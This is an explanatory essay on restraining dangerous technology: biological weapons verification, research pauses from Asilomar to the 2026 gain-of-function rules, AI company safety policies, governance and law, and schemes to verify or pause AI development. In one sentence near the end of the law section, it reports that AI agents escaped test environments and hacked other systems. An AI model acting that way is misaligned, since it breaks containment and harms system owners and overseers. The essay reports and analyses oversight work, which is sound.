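The theory also fits the timing of the biological weapons ban poorly. Scientists learned to transfer genes between organisms in 1973, the year after the BWC opened for signature, and the first genetically engineered drug won American approval in 1982. The biotechnology industry was therefore too small in 1972 to be the main reason for leaving out inspectors. Soviet secrecy and American indifference are better explanations, and the Soviet change of mind in 1987 does much to explain why the CWC included inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe rate the BWC as moderate support for their theory, which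 seems generous, since they expected almost no agreement in the dead zone. They also suggest that no treaty might have been better than one the Soviet Union could break undetected.

They may give too little weight in this comparison to their first feature, the difficulty of telling uses apart. Inspectors can weigh a chemical and ask where the missing tonnes went. Living organisms multiply, so a laboratory can replace whatever someone takes, and inspectors learn very little from the accounts. Elisa Harris's *Concluding Observations*, a comparison of nuclear, biological and information technology, adds that exporting countries control exports of more than 125 pathogens and toxins, whereas a nuclear bomb depends mainly on two materials. She also thinks that making and spreading an effective biological weapon is still much harder than most people believe, which leaves inspectors some large and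 unusual activities to look for.

### The protocol of 2001

The Soviet and Iraqi revelations persuaded BWC members to try to add inspections. From 1995 they negotiated a protocol under which governments would declare their biodefence programmes and most sensitive laboratories, a new organisation would visit some of these sites, and members could request an investigation of a suspected violation. By the spring of 2001 they had a nearly complete draft.

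In July 2001 the United States rejected the protocol. American officials said it would not catch cheats but would put biodefence and business secrets at risk. These objections closely match the two problems in Vaynman and Volpe's theory, which fits 2001 much better than 1972. Harris confirms that American biotechnology and drug companies opposed on-site inspections.

Military secrecy probably mattered too. That September, newspapers revealed that the United States had been running secret biodefence projects, including one to build a copy of a Soviet germ bomb and test it without live agents. American officials considered the work legal because its purpose was defensive. A foreign government might reasonably have wondered whether it was defensive, as the Americans would have if Russia had done the same.

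The American criticism of the protocol was partly right. Occasional visits to declared laboratories would probably have missed a determined government's secret ones, just as routine visits missed secret sites in Iraq's nuclear programme. But the protocol would also have allowed investigations elsewhere, and even visits that cannot prove innocence force a cheating government to deceive more people. Rejecting the protocol left members with no inspections. The Arms Control Association's *The 2006 Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference* (2006) argued that only a permanent body like the OPCW could monitor compliance continuously.

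### The talks in 2026

President Trump unexpectedly reopened the subject in September 2025, when he told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged members to use the political opening instead of analysing the proposal's details.

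American officials gave few details at a lunchtime event in Geneva in December, which The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) describes. The senior official, Thomas DiNanno, suggested that AI could help governments fill in their yearly reports, flag worrying research and screen orders for DNA. He said it might "possibly support eventual verification measures", but offered no plan for any. Most of the uses he listed would help a government that wants to comply. Even if AI analyses the reports, someone must still check that they are true, and none of these proposals would let an outsider into a closed laboratory.

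That same month, a working group set up in 2022 missed its deadline for finishing recommendations to strengthen the BWC. Russia then blocked the agenda of the members' annual meeting. The group's draft report proposed another working group to develop measures for compliance and verification, possibly including legally binding ones, but it did not propose inspections.

By the end of its August 2026 session, the group had made progress on a body to review new science, but members still disagreed about export controls on biological materials and equipment, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). They had five negotiating days left. Its last session opened in Geneva on 7 December with a video message from UN secretary-general António Guterres, who said the BWC still provided no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against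 spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026)). Any recommendations will go to a review conference in 2027, where a single member can block agreement.

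## Research pauses and rules on dangerous experiments

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids turning germs into weapons, but it allows scientists to make a germ more dangerous if their purpose is peaceful. Most limits on such experiments come from scientists themselves or from the agencies that fund them. Several times since 1974, biologists have tried to stop a line of research before anyone had carried it out. The Chicago physicists who wrote to Washington in June 1945 were too late to do this, because the army had almost finished the bomb.

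### The pause on recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a common gut bacterium. The virus causes tumours in hamsters, and other biologists worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so Berg put the experiment off. In 1973, researchers in California found a simple way to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria. Many laboratories would soon be able to make this "recombinant DNA".

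Berg then chaired a National Academy of Sciences committee, which published a letter in July 1974 asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to write safety guidelines, and called for an international meeting.

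About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They argued for three days about risks that nobody had measured. On the last evening, lawyers explained that victims could sue a scientist whose bacteria made them ill. The next morning, nearly everyone voted to end the pause for most experiments, provided that laboratories were better sealed the more dangerous the work seemed. Riskier work also required weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. They thought a few experiments were too dangerous to do with the precautions then available.

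In June 1976 NIH turned this agreement into guidelines. NIH still applies them as a condition of funding, and only to institutions it supports (NIH, 2026).

No one is known to have broken the 1974 pause. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and their leaders knew one another. Several had signed the letter, giving up their own head start. The meeting was only seven months away, and no army or company was pressing them for results. After 1976, most American biologists also needed NIH funding. When Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on two patients abroad in 1980 without his university's approval, he lost some of his grants. Sandberg argues in *Differential Technology Development* that research is easier to restrain than a finished technology because researchers mostly work openly and want funding and prestige.

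The organisers of Asilomar invited journalists and a few lawyers, but no environmental groups, laboratory technicians or people who lived near the laboratories. They also kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held its own hearings and stopped the riskier experiments there for about seven months. The secret Soviet biological weapons programme ignored the guidelines. Bills to extend the guidelines to private companies failed in Congress, so companies followed them voluntarily.

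NIH began relaxing the guidelines within three years, as evidence grew that the hazard was smaller than Berg's committee had feared. The pause may not have prevented any disaster, but it did little harm and gave biologists time to assess the hazard. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing the guidelines with a policy that also covers natural pathogens.

### From bird flu to the 2024 policy

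"Gain-of-function" research gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Most of it is harmless, but in 2011 scientists announced that they had made a bird flu virus that could pass between mammals. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* describes how bird flu researchers then voluntarily halted their work until January 2013. The disputed experiments were already finished, so the halt could only delay later work.

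In October 2014, after several accidents at government laboratories, the White House stopped funding new experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more infectious or harmful. BioWorld's *Regulatory front* (2014) reports that the White House also encouraged scientists already doing such work to stop voluntarily, whoever funded it. The pause at first covered 18 federally funded projects, seven of which later received exemptions.

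In 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes NIH, replaced the 2014 pause with a review of each risky proposal before funding. No other agency set up such a process, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). By January 2022 the department had reviewed and approved three projects, including two that the pause had delayed (Congressional Research Service, 2022).

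The review depended on officials recognising which proposals were dangerous enough to need it. NIH funded work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China that produced hybrid bat coronaviruses, and decided that neither the pause nor the review applied. Defenders of that decision say the original virus could already infect human cells, so the work had not made it more transmissible. Critics think the rules should have covered the work. The COVID-19 pandemic made this argument much more heated, though nobody has established whether the virus that caused it came from a laboratory.

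A May 2024 White House policy extended special review to more experiments, though to fewer than officials had first proposed, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime critic of the old rules, gave the policy an A minus (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). His main complaint was that the public would learn too little about the research under review.

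Universities were preparing to apply the policy from 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump ordered officials to replace it. His order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), also called for suspending federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research". It gave officials 120 days to write a new policy, but they took 441.

In the meantime, NIH had to decide which projects were dangerous, and it refused to consider requests for exceptions. It suspended more than 40 awards. Treatment Action Group, a health advocacy organisation, counted at least 22 that dealt with tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Yet Reason (2025) reported signs in September that NIH was still funding risky work on viruses. The suspension may therefore have included projects that weren't dangerous and missed some that were.

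### The rules since July 2026

The policy that the United States Government (2026) issued on 20 July bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. It lists seven outcomes, such as making an organism more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist vaccines or treatment, or recreating an extinct one. The ban covers research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of these and could seriously harm society. Research that only might do so can still get money after a review:

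1. The applicant judges whether the project might fall under the ban and signs a statement.
2. If it might, the applicant and a committee of at least five experts at the institution weigh its risks and benefits.
3. If an agency is considering funding the project, they write a fuller assessment and a plan for changing the experiments so that none of them breaks the ban.
4. A single federal review body makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days, and the agency decides.
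5. Once the work starts, the committee checks it at least once a year. If it may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, the researcher must stop immediately and tell the agency within 24 hours.

Violators can lose their current federal funding and any new federal money for the life sciences for up to five years, which gives an ambitious scientist a strong reason to comply. But the process still begins with the applicant's judgement, and the review body may audit no more than a quarter of the statements that a project is safe. The policy calls this body independent, although federal agencies set it up and officials sit on it.

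Lipsitch said agencies could apply the policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Much depends on what they count as a "substantial risk" and a significant harm. The biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall thinks the policy is meant to discourage infectious disease research in general. A representative of the American Society for Microbiology said the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting useful work (CIDRAP, *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

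The benefits are also hard to weigh. *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the research had improved knowledge of how pathogens spread and cause disease. There was broad agreement that the research could be dangerous, but not on how far it had led directly to vaccines or treatments.

According to the policy, stopping all such research would take a new law. Institutions that receive federal money for the life sciences must report relevant work paid for by others, but the policy only encourages fully private laboratories to adopt similar checks. A separate federal programme controls who may hold listed pathogens. Otherwise, federal rules generally do not cover privately funded research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). The 1976 guidelines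 left a similar gap for privately funded research.

Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the suspended projects cannot resume until the review body exists and agencies have issued detailed guidance. The policy gives two deadlines for the guidance, 17 November in one part and mid-January in another. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of rule changes that includes an NIH notice from 16 November, still shows the guidance as pending.

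### He Jiankui's gene-edited babies

In December 2015 an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo until scientists had resolved the safety questions and there was broad public agreement. China already had guidelines against doing so, but they carried no clear penalty.

In November 2018 the biophysicist He Jiankui announced in Hong Kong the recent birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He wanted to make them resistant to HIV, although there were safer ways to prevent infection. A third child with edited genes was born in 2019. That December, a Chinese court found that He and two colleagues had forged ethical approval documents, and sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

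The norm against implanting edited embryos led He Jiankui to work in secret but did not stop him. Several foreign scientists knew something of his plans, and some advised him against them, but none alerted the public, and they had no obvious authority to report to. NIH's grant holders in the 1970s knew who could punish them and how, whereas the rules on embryo editing became much clearer only after the births. China made implanting edited embryos a crime in 2021. No further births are publicly known, so the scandal and the punishment may have strengthened the norm, but only after three children had been born from edited embryos.

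### The warning about mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, which they thought were at least a decade away. Many biological molecules can exist in left- and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. Living things build their proteins from left-handed parts and their DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would do the reverse. The immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise it, and the viruses and microbes that prey on ordinary bacteria might not be able to attack it.

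Some of the 38 had been working towards mirror cells. The group recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, or fund attempts to do so, unless strong evidence showed it would be safe. They still supported research on individual mirror molecules, which may make long-lasting drugs. In 2025 scientists met in Paris and Manchester to discuss where the limits should be. These limits are hard to set because a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, would be useful for making such drugs but would also be a large step towards a mirror cell.

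The funding ban in the American policy of July 2026 covers the creation of mirror organisms. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the policy, reports that no government had yet passed a law against such research and that scientists disagreed about a ban.

This attempt resembles the 1974 pause in that few laboratories have the necessary skills and some leading researchers support restraint. There is also little demand for a mirror bacterium. But so far scientists have had to give up only something they could not yet do. Restraint will become harder if the technique gets cheap enough for many laboratories to try.

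### Will whatever can be built be built?

In his technology completion conjecture, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that people will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities" that possible technologies could provide, unless science and technology effectively stop. If he is right, a ban can only delay the ability to make a dangerous technology.

The "unilateralist's curse" is the problem that when many groups can each act alone, a harmful action becomes more likely as their number grows, even if they all mean well. Suppose that each of 20 laboratories could do an experiment that would be a mistake, and each has a 5% chance of going ahead. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With 100 laboratories it is over 99%. In 1939 Leo Szilard asked other physicists to keep their results on nuclear chain reactions secret, but a group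 in Paris published anyway.

Outside review can greatly reduce this risk. If each laboratory also needed approval from a reviewer who wrongly agreed 5% of the time, the chance that any of the 20 went ahead would fall to about 5%. That assumes the reviewers' errors are independent of the laboratories' and that nobody forges an approval.

Sandberg compares past attempts to ban or restrict technologies:

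| Attempt | Result | Probable reason |
|---|---|---|
| American limits on exporting encryption, 1990s | Largely failed | Software crosses borders easily |
| American ban on federal funding for research that harms embryos, 1996 | Research continued | States and private funders paid |
| Treaty against weather warfare, 1977 | No useful weapon so far | The technology worked badly |
| Ban on blinding laser weapons, 1995 | Mostly held | Little military interest |
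| Bans on human reproductive cloning after 1996 | Mostly held | Little demand |

He concludes that bans work best when the technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single authority can enforce the ban. None of the bans he studied was completely effective.

Human cloning is probably the best case against the conjecture. In 2018, Chinese scientists announced the first monkeys cloned by the method that produced Dolly the sheep, so human cloning may well be possible, yet there is no confirmed human clone. A believer can reply that someone will eventually clone a human, and no example can disprove the conjecture because it has no deadline. Sandberg also counts a capability as achieved if a civilisation could have the technology whenever it wanted. On that reading, the conjecture could be true even if a ban succeeded in preventing anyone from ever making a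 mirror bacterium.

### When delay is worth having

From the record, pauses seem usually to delay research, though they may prevent it altogether when few people want the result, as with human cloning. Even a delay can lower the total risk. A 1% yearly chance of disaster, as in the earlier nuclear example, amounts to a 39.5% chance over fifty years. Delaying a new technology with that risk by ten years would cut the total to 33%, because the danger would last for only forty of the fifty years. If scientists used the delay to develop defences that halved the yearly risk, the total would fall to 18%.

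Most of the benefit in this example comes from what people do during the delay. Sandberg therefore favours speeding up protective technologies so they arrive before the dangerous ones. For pathogens, these include vaccines against whole families of viruses and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. From July 2027, NIH will require the researchers it funds to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow the national screening policy.

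Delay can also do harm if it holds up a treatment, or if careful laboratories stop while careless ones continue. The second problem is especially serious for proposals to pause AI, because many well-funded companies want the technology. The 1974 pause largely avoided both problems because it was short, covered only certain experiments and had the support of the laboratories able to do them. The suspension of May 2025 has already lasted more than twice as long, and its benefit to tuberculosis researchers is much less clear.

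## AI developers: company promises, boards and law

Several AI companies are spending enormous sums to get ahead of one another, whereas the biologists who paused recombinant DNA research in 1974 had no companies pressing them for results. The leaders of these AI companies also say the technology could be catastrophic. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Until recently, the companies themselves set almost all the limits on what they could build.

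### Thresholds that a company sets for itself

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a Responsible Scaling Policy. It describes abilities that would make AI more dangerous and the precautions the company plans to take once its models have them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar documents.

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research, since each generation of models might then help build the next before anyone had checked it properly. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic can meet this threshold in two ways. It could have a model able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It could also find that its models are improving, or expect them to improve, twice as fast as they would without much help from AI. In that second case, AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of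 the doubling, and further acceleration must look likely. Expectations count because, by the time test scores show that progress has doubled, the research behind them is finished.

Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. It plans to record all critical development work, use AI to watch for suspicious behaviour by staff and models, and publish its findings for outside review. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

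A company can also rewrite its thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has sections on updated thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons. An update may fix a bad definition, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects companies to modify or sidestep a threshold when crossing it seems harmless. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so one careless competitor could weaken OpenAI's commitments.

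### Who measures the danger?

Anthropic decides for itself whether it has crossed its thresholds, but it has let outsiders check some of its reasoning, mainly METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR (2026) found in May that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that automated research posed little risk, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey.

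The public version of the August report put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In the private version, the company put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was accurate about that indicator but hid how close the company was to its own threshold.

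In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

METR also spent eleven weeks studying internal data and interviewing Anthropic's researchers. Most of its team concluded that by October the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is rough, and the team would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interpreted these findings as showing that Anthropic had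 already crossed its threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of an earlier, lighter review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), though it removed nothing. IAEA inspectors, by contrast, report to their agency's board whether or not the inspected government likes what they found.

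Meanwhile Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Zinner compares the wording in three versions of the prospectus, beginning with the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). On 26 October the company warned investors in that version that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. It did not publish the forecasts.

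METR's outside review clearly helped, because it revealed a difference between the public and private accounts that readers could not have found themselves. It is less clear whether the review led Anthropic to change its conclusion. A company selling shares also has reasons to appear both fast and careful, so its motives are hard to infer from the filing.

Even an honest company can report only the problems it finds. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the August report disclosed an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous uses. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier and raised its past estimate of the risk from chemical and biological misuse.

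### Trustees, directors and employees

Some founders have tried to protect their companies' promises by giving power to people who would not profit from breaking them. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, elects most of the board.

Anthropic's planned share sale would leave outside investors with little say. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists five classes of common stock, only one of which is for sale. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the seven co-founders would hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters through a single special share. This arrangement protects the company from shareholders who want faster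 profits, but it gives the founders much of the power that the trust was supposed to check. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company only once enough founders have left. It could then be a useful check on their successors.

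OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, and the nonprofit's board later controlled a profit-making subsidiary. On 17 November 2023 four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but they gave the public no examples. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, including Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal. Within five days Altman was back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

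OpenAI's directors had the legal right to choose the chief executive, but the staff had the skills and Microsoft had the computers, and both could go elsewhere. The directors' position was a little like having the authority to use a weapon that someone else holds. Staff power could be a safeguard in another case, since an AI company can do little if most of its engineers refuse to work. In 2023, however, the staff used it to oppose the chief executive's dismissal without having seen the board's evidence. A law firm's review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety, so the episode is weak evidence of how a board would act on a clear danger. It does show that a board needs the support of staff and investors, or at least a convincing public explanation, for a dismissal to last.

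In December 2024, OpenAI proposed ending its nonprofit's control of the company, but it dropped the idea in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who enforce the law on charities. When OpenAI completed its restructuring that October, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26% of the new public benefit corporation and Microsoft held about 27%. The foundation kept the right to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. Its safety committee could halt the release of a model, and on safety questions the directors had to put OpenAI's mission ahead of shareholders' returns. But nearly the same people sat on both boards, so the foundation's directors were largely supervising themselves. The nonprofit probably kept control because the state officials could go to court and the company could not dismiss them.

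### What the law can require

Outside China, the European Union has the strongest powers over AI companies. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict its sale in the EU, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. If its revenue stayed at that level for a year, the largest fine it could face would be about $2 billion.

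The Commission may soon use these powers. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a report that the Commission planned to formally investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, this gap in the law matters because models can speed up AI research inside a company long before the company sells them.

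In the United States, most binding rules come from the states. California's law on advanced models, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It also protects employees who report serious dangers. The law makes it risky for a company to break its published promises, but lets the company decide most of what it promises. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about as much as Anthropic earned every eight minutes that quarter. New York has passed a similar law, due to take effect in January 2027.

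President Trump opposes a patchwork of state rules, and in December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Members of Congress disagree about what should replace them. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating. Under the bill, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. That would be hard to show, because AI developers themselves can miss an acceleration in the technology until it has happened. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The bill would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic admitted was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

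### Can competitors agree to slow down?

Anthropic's refusal to follow the strictest recommendations on its own is understandable if its rivals would then overtake it. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's business plan depends on using AI to improve AI, and that the company tells investors it will lose to competitors if it fails at this. The obvious remedy is an agreement among the companies.

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed one. Companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would go past each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) also describes the yardstick they suggested, a measure of how well a model predicts text called perplexity. If a model gives probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ to the *n* words that actually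 come next in a passage, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

A model that gives each correct word a probability of one-eighth has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Better models score lower. The measure is attractive because it gives a single number that any company can calculate.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Limiting perplexity would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. This can make a model much more capable without improving its predictions of ordinary text. The objection is serious because a limit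 on the wrong quantity could change how companies improve their models without slowing the race. Still, publishing the figures was a small step towards openness between rivals.

An agreement might also be illegal. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, arguing that the companies' leaders had made an unlawful agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work did not have to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators. A law imposing the same limit on every company would avoid the problem, but only within one country.

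### What resembles uranium and what does not

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The closest parallel is between bomb material and the advanced chips used to train AI models. Both are scarce physical goods that only a few suppliers can make. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) argues that chips may be easier to control than bomb material. Each type of equipment on the main nuclear export list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies. The largest training runs also need huge data centres, which are expensive and hard to hide. Belfield warns that this advantage would shrink if better methods let developers do the same work with less computing or spread it over many sites.

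The comparison with nuclear weapons fails once an AI model exists, because anyone who obtains its files, unlike someone who steals a warhead, can make unlimited copies. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) adds that users can cheaply remove the safety training from a model that a company has released openly. Businesses also want AI far more than they ever wanted plutonium. In 2023, companies around the world built 51 notable AI models and governments built two, so a treaty between governments would have to restrain an industry that most of them do not own.

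Klyman and Piliero overstate the contrast when they claim that nuclear technology has hard lines between peaceful and military use while AI has none. The same plants can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs, as the Acheson–Lilienthal board recognised. Their argument that AI lacks a plateau is stronger. A state with enough surviving warheads to destroy its enemy gains little from building more, so two nuclear rivals can agree to stop at roughly equal numbers. Nobody has identified a level of AI ability beyond which more would bring no advantage.

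AI has not caused a catastrophe comparable to Hiroshima. Klyman and Piliero describe nuclear controls as a response to the atomic bombings and hope that it will not take a similar catastrophe to bring about controls on AI. But the main proposals for nuclear control came before the bombings, and the bombings did not produce an agreement.

Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear technology is still useful where the two differ, because we can also learn from nuclear policies that would fail for AI. One such lesson, from work by Boudreaux and colleagues that Hatz reviews, is that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead. The Soviet Union thought the Baruch Plan would do this for the United States, which is also the leader in AI today.

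### Checking a limit on AI

Researchers have begun to work out how the United States and China might check that the other is complying with a limit on AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes mainly tracking chips, because secret data centres may be hard to find. Inspectors would locate the chips, then collect evidence that nobody is using them for a forbidden training run.

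| Method | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Declared chips are still in place | Governments must admit foreigners, and smuggled chips escape the count |
| Chips answer timed signals from distant servers | A chip's approximate location | Someone who extracts the chip's secret key can fake its location |
| Inspectors re-run a sample of declared work | A data centre's records are true | Both sides must trust the computers that do it |
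| Narrow data links between groups of chips | The groups can serve users but cannot easily train a large model together | New training methods may need less communication |
| Interviews and protection for whistleblowers | Almost anything the staff know | Staff may be too loyal or frightened to talk |

The timed signals work because nothing travels faster than light. A chip that replies within a hundredth of a second must be within 1,500 km of the server.

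Accounting for a data centre's work is difficult in the same way as accounting for plutonium. If 10,000 chips run for 90 days, they provide 21.6 million chip-hours, and inspectors who can verify 95% of the work will leave about 1.1 million unexplained. That gap is too small to hide a forbidden training run that takes 5 million chip-hours. But the computing needed for a run tends to shrink, unlike the significant quantity of plutonium. If better methods halve it every year, a run will need only about 0.6 million chip-hours after three years, and the same gap will be large enough to hide one.

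Scher and Thiergart think that governments with enough political will could verify many kinds of agreement even at short notice, because physical access can often replace technology that does not yet exist. But most of their methods would need years of development. They expect tests of whether a model is dangerous to be especially hard to rely on, because the science behind them is immature.

### How long a pause could last

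*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines a plan for the United States and China to pause AI development from 2035 to 2040 under mutual inspection. Gan assumes that computing capacity would keep doubling every six months during the pause. A country that secretly resumed development would therefore advance much faster late in the pause than at the start, leaving the other country less time to respond.

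In Gan's example, one country is six months behind. It would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had just stopped, because most of its progress comes from copying the leader, and there is less to copy as the gap closes. Two years into the pause, it would need only 5.7 months. A shorter catch-up time leaves less time to respond to cheating, so deterring it requires more intensive monitoring. Once the catch-up time falls below about 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause, the burden of deterring cheating outweighs the benefit of the pause for at least one of the countries.

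| Change to the example | How long the pause is worth keeping |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Both countries do matched, verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never is |

All of these fall well short of the planned five years. Gan presents the numbers as an illustration, so the dates deserve little weight, but the mechanism is plausible. If accumulating chips shortens the time to respond, an agreement that limited new chips as well as new models should last longer.

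The agreement would also need rules for ending. Most proposals treat a pause as temporary, but Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, found that none of the arms and environmental treaties in a survey of past agreements states when its work is done. They mostly explain how a dissatisfied member can leave. Finke compares several possible rules for relaxing a limit on AI:

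- A fixed date is easy to verify, but companies may spend the pause preparing to race when it ends, whether or not AI has become safer.
- A panel of experts could judge the danger more directly, but governments may not accept its verdict, and companies would have a strong interest in influencing it.
- A rule that the limit never ends would bind countries even after the danger had passed, so fewer would join.

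Finke recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safe development. Leaving those conditions until later postpones the hardest question, but a treaty that had to answer it first might never be signed. Members could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a large AI data centre has taken so far. Short notice protects a country that sees an outsider catching up, but it gives the other members little time to respond.
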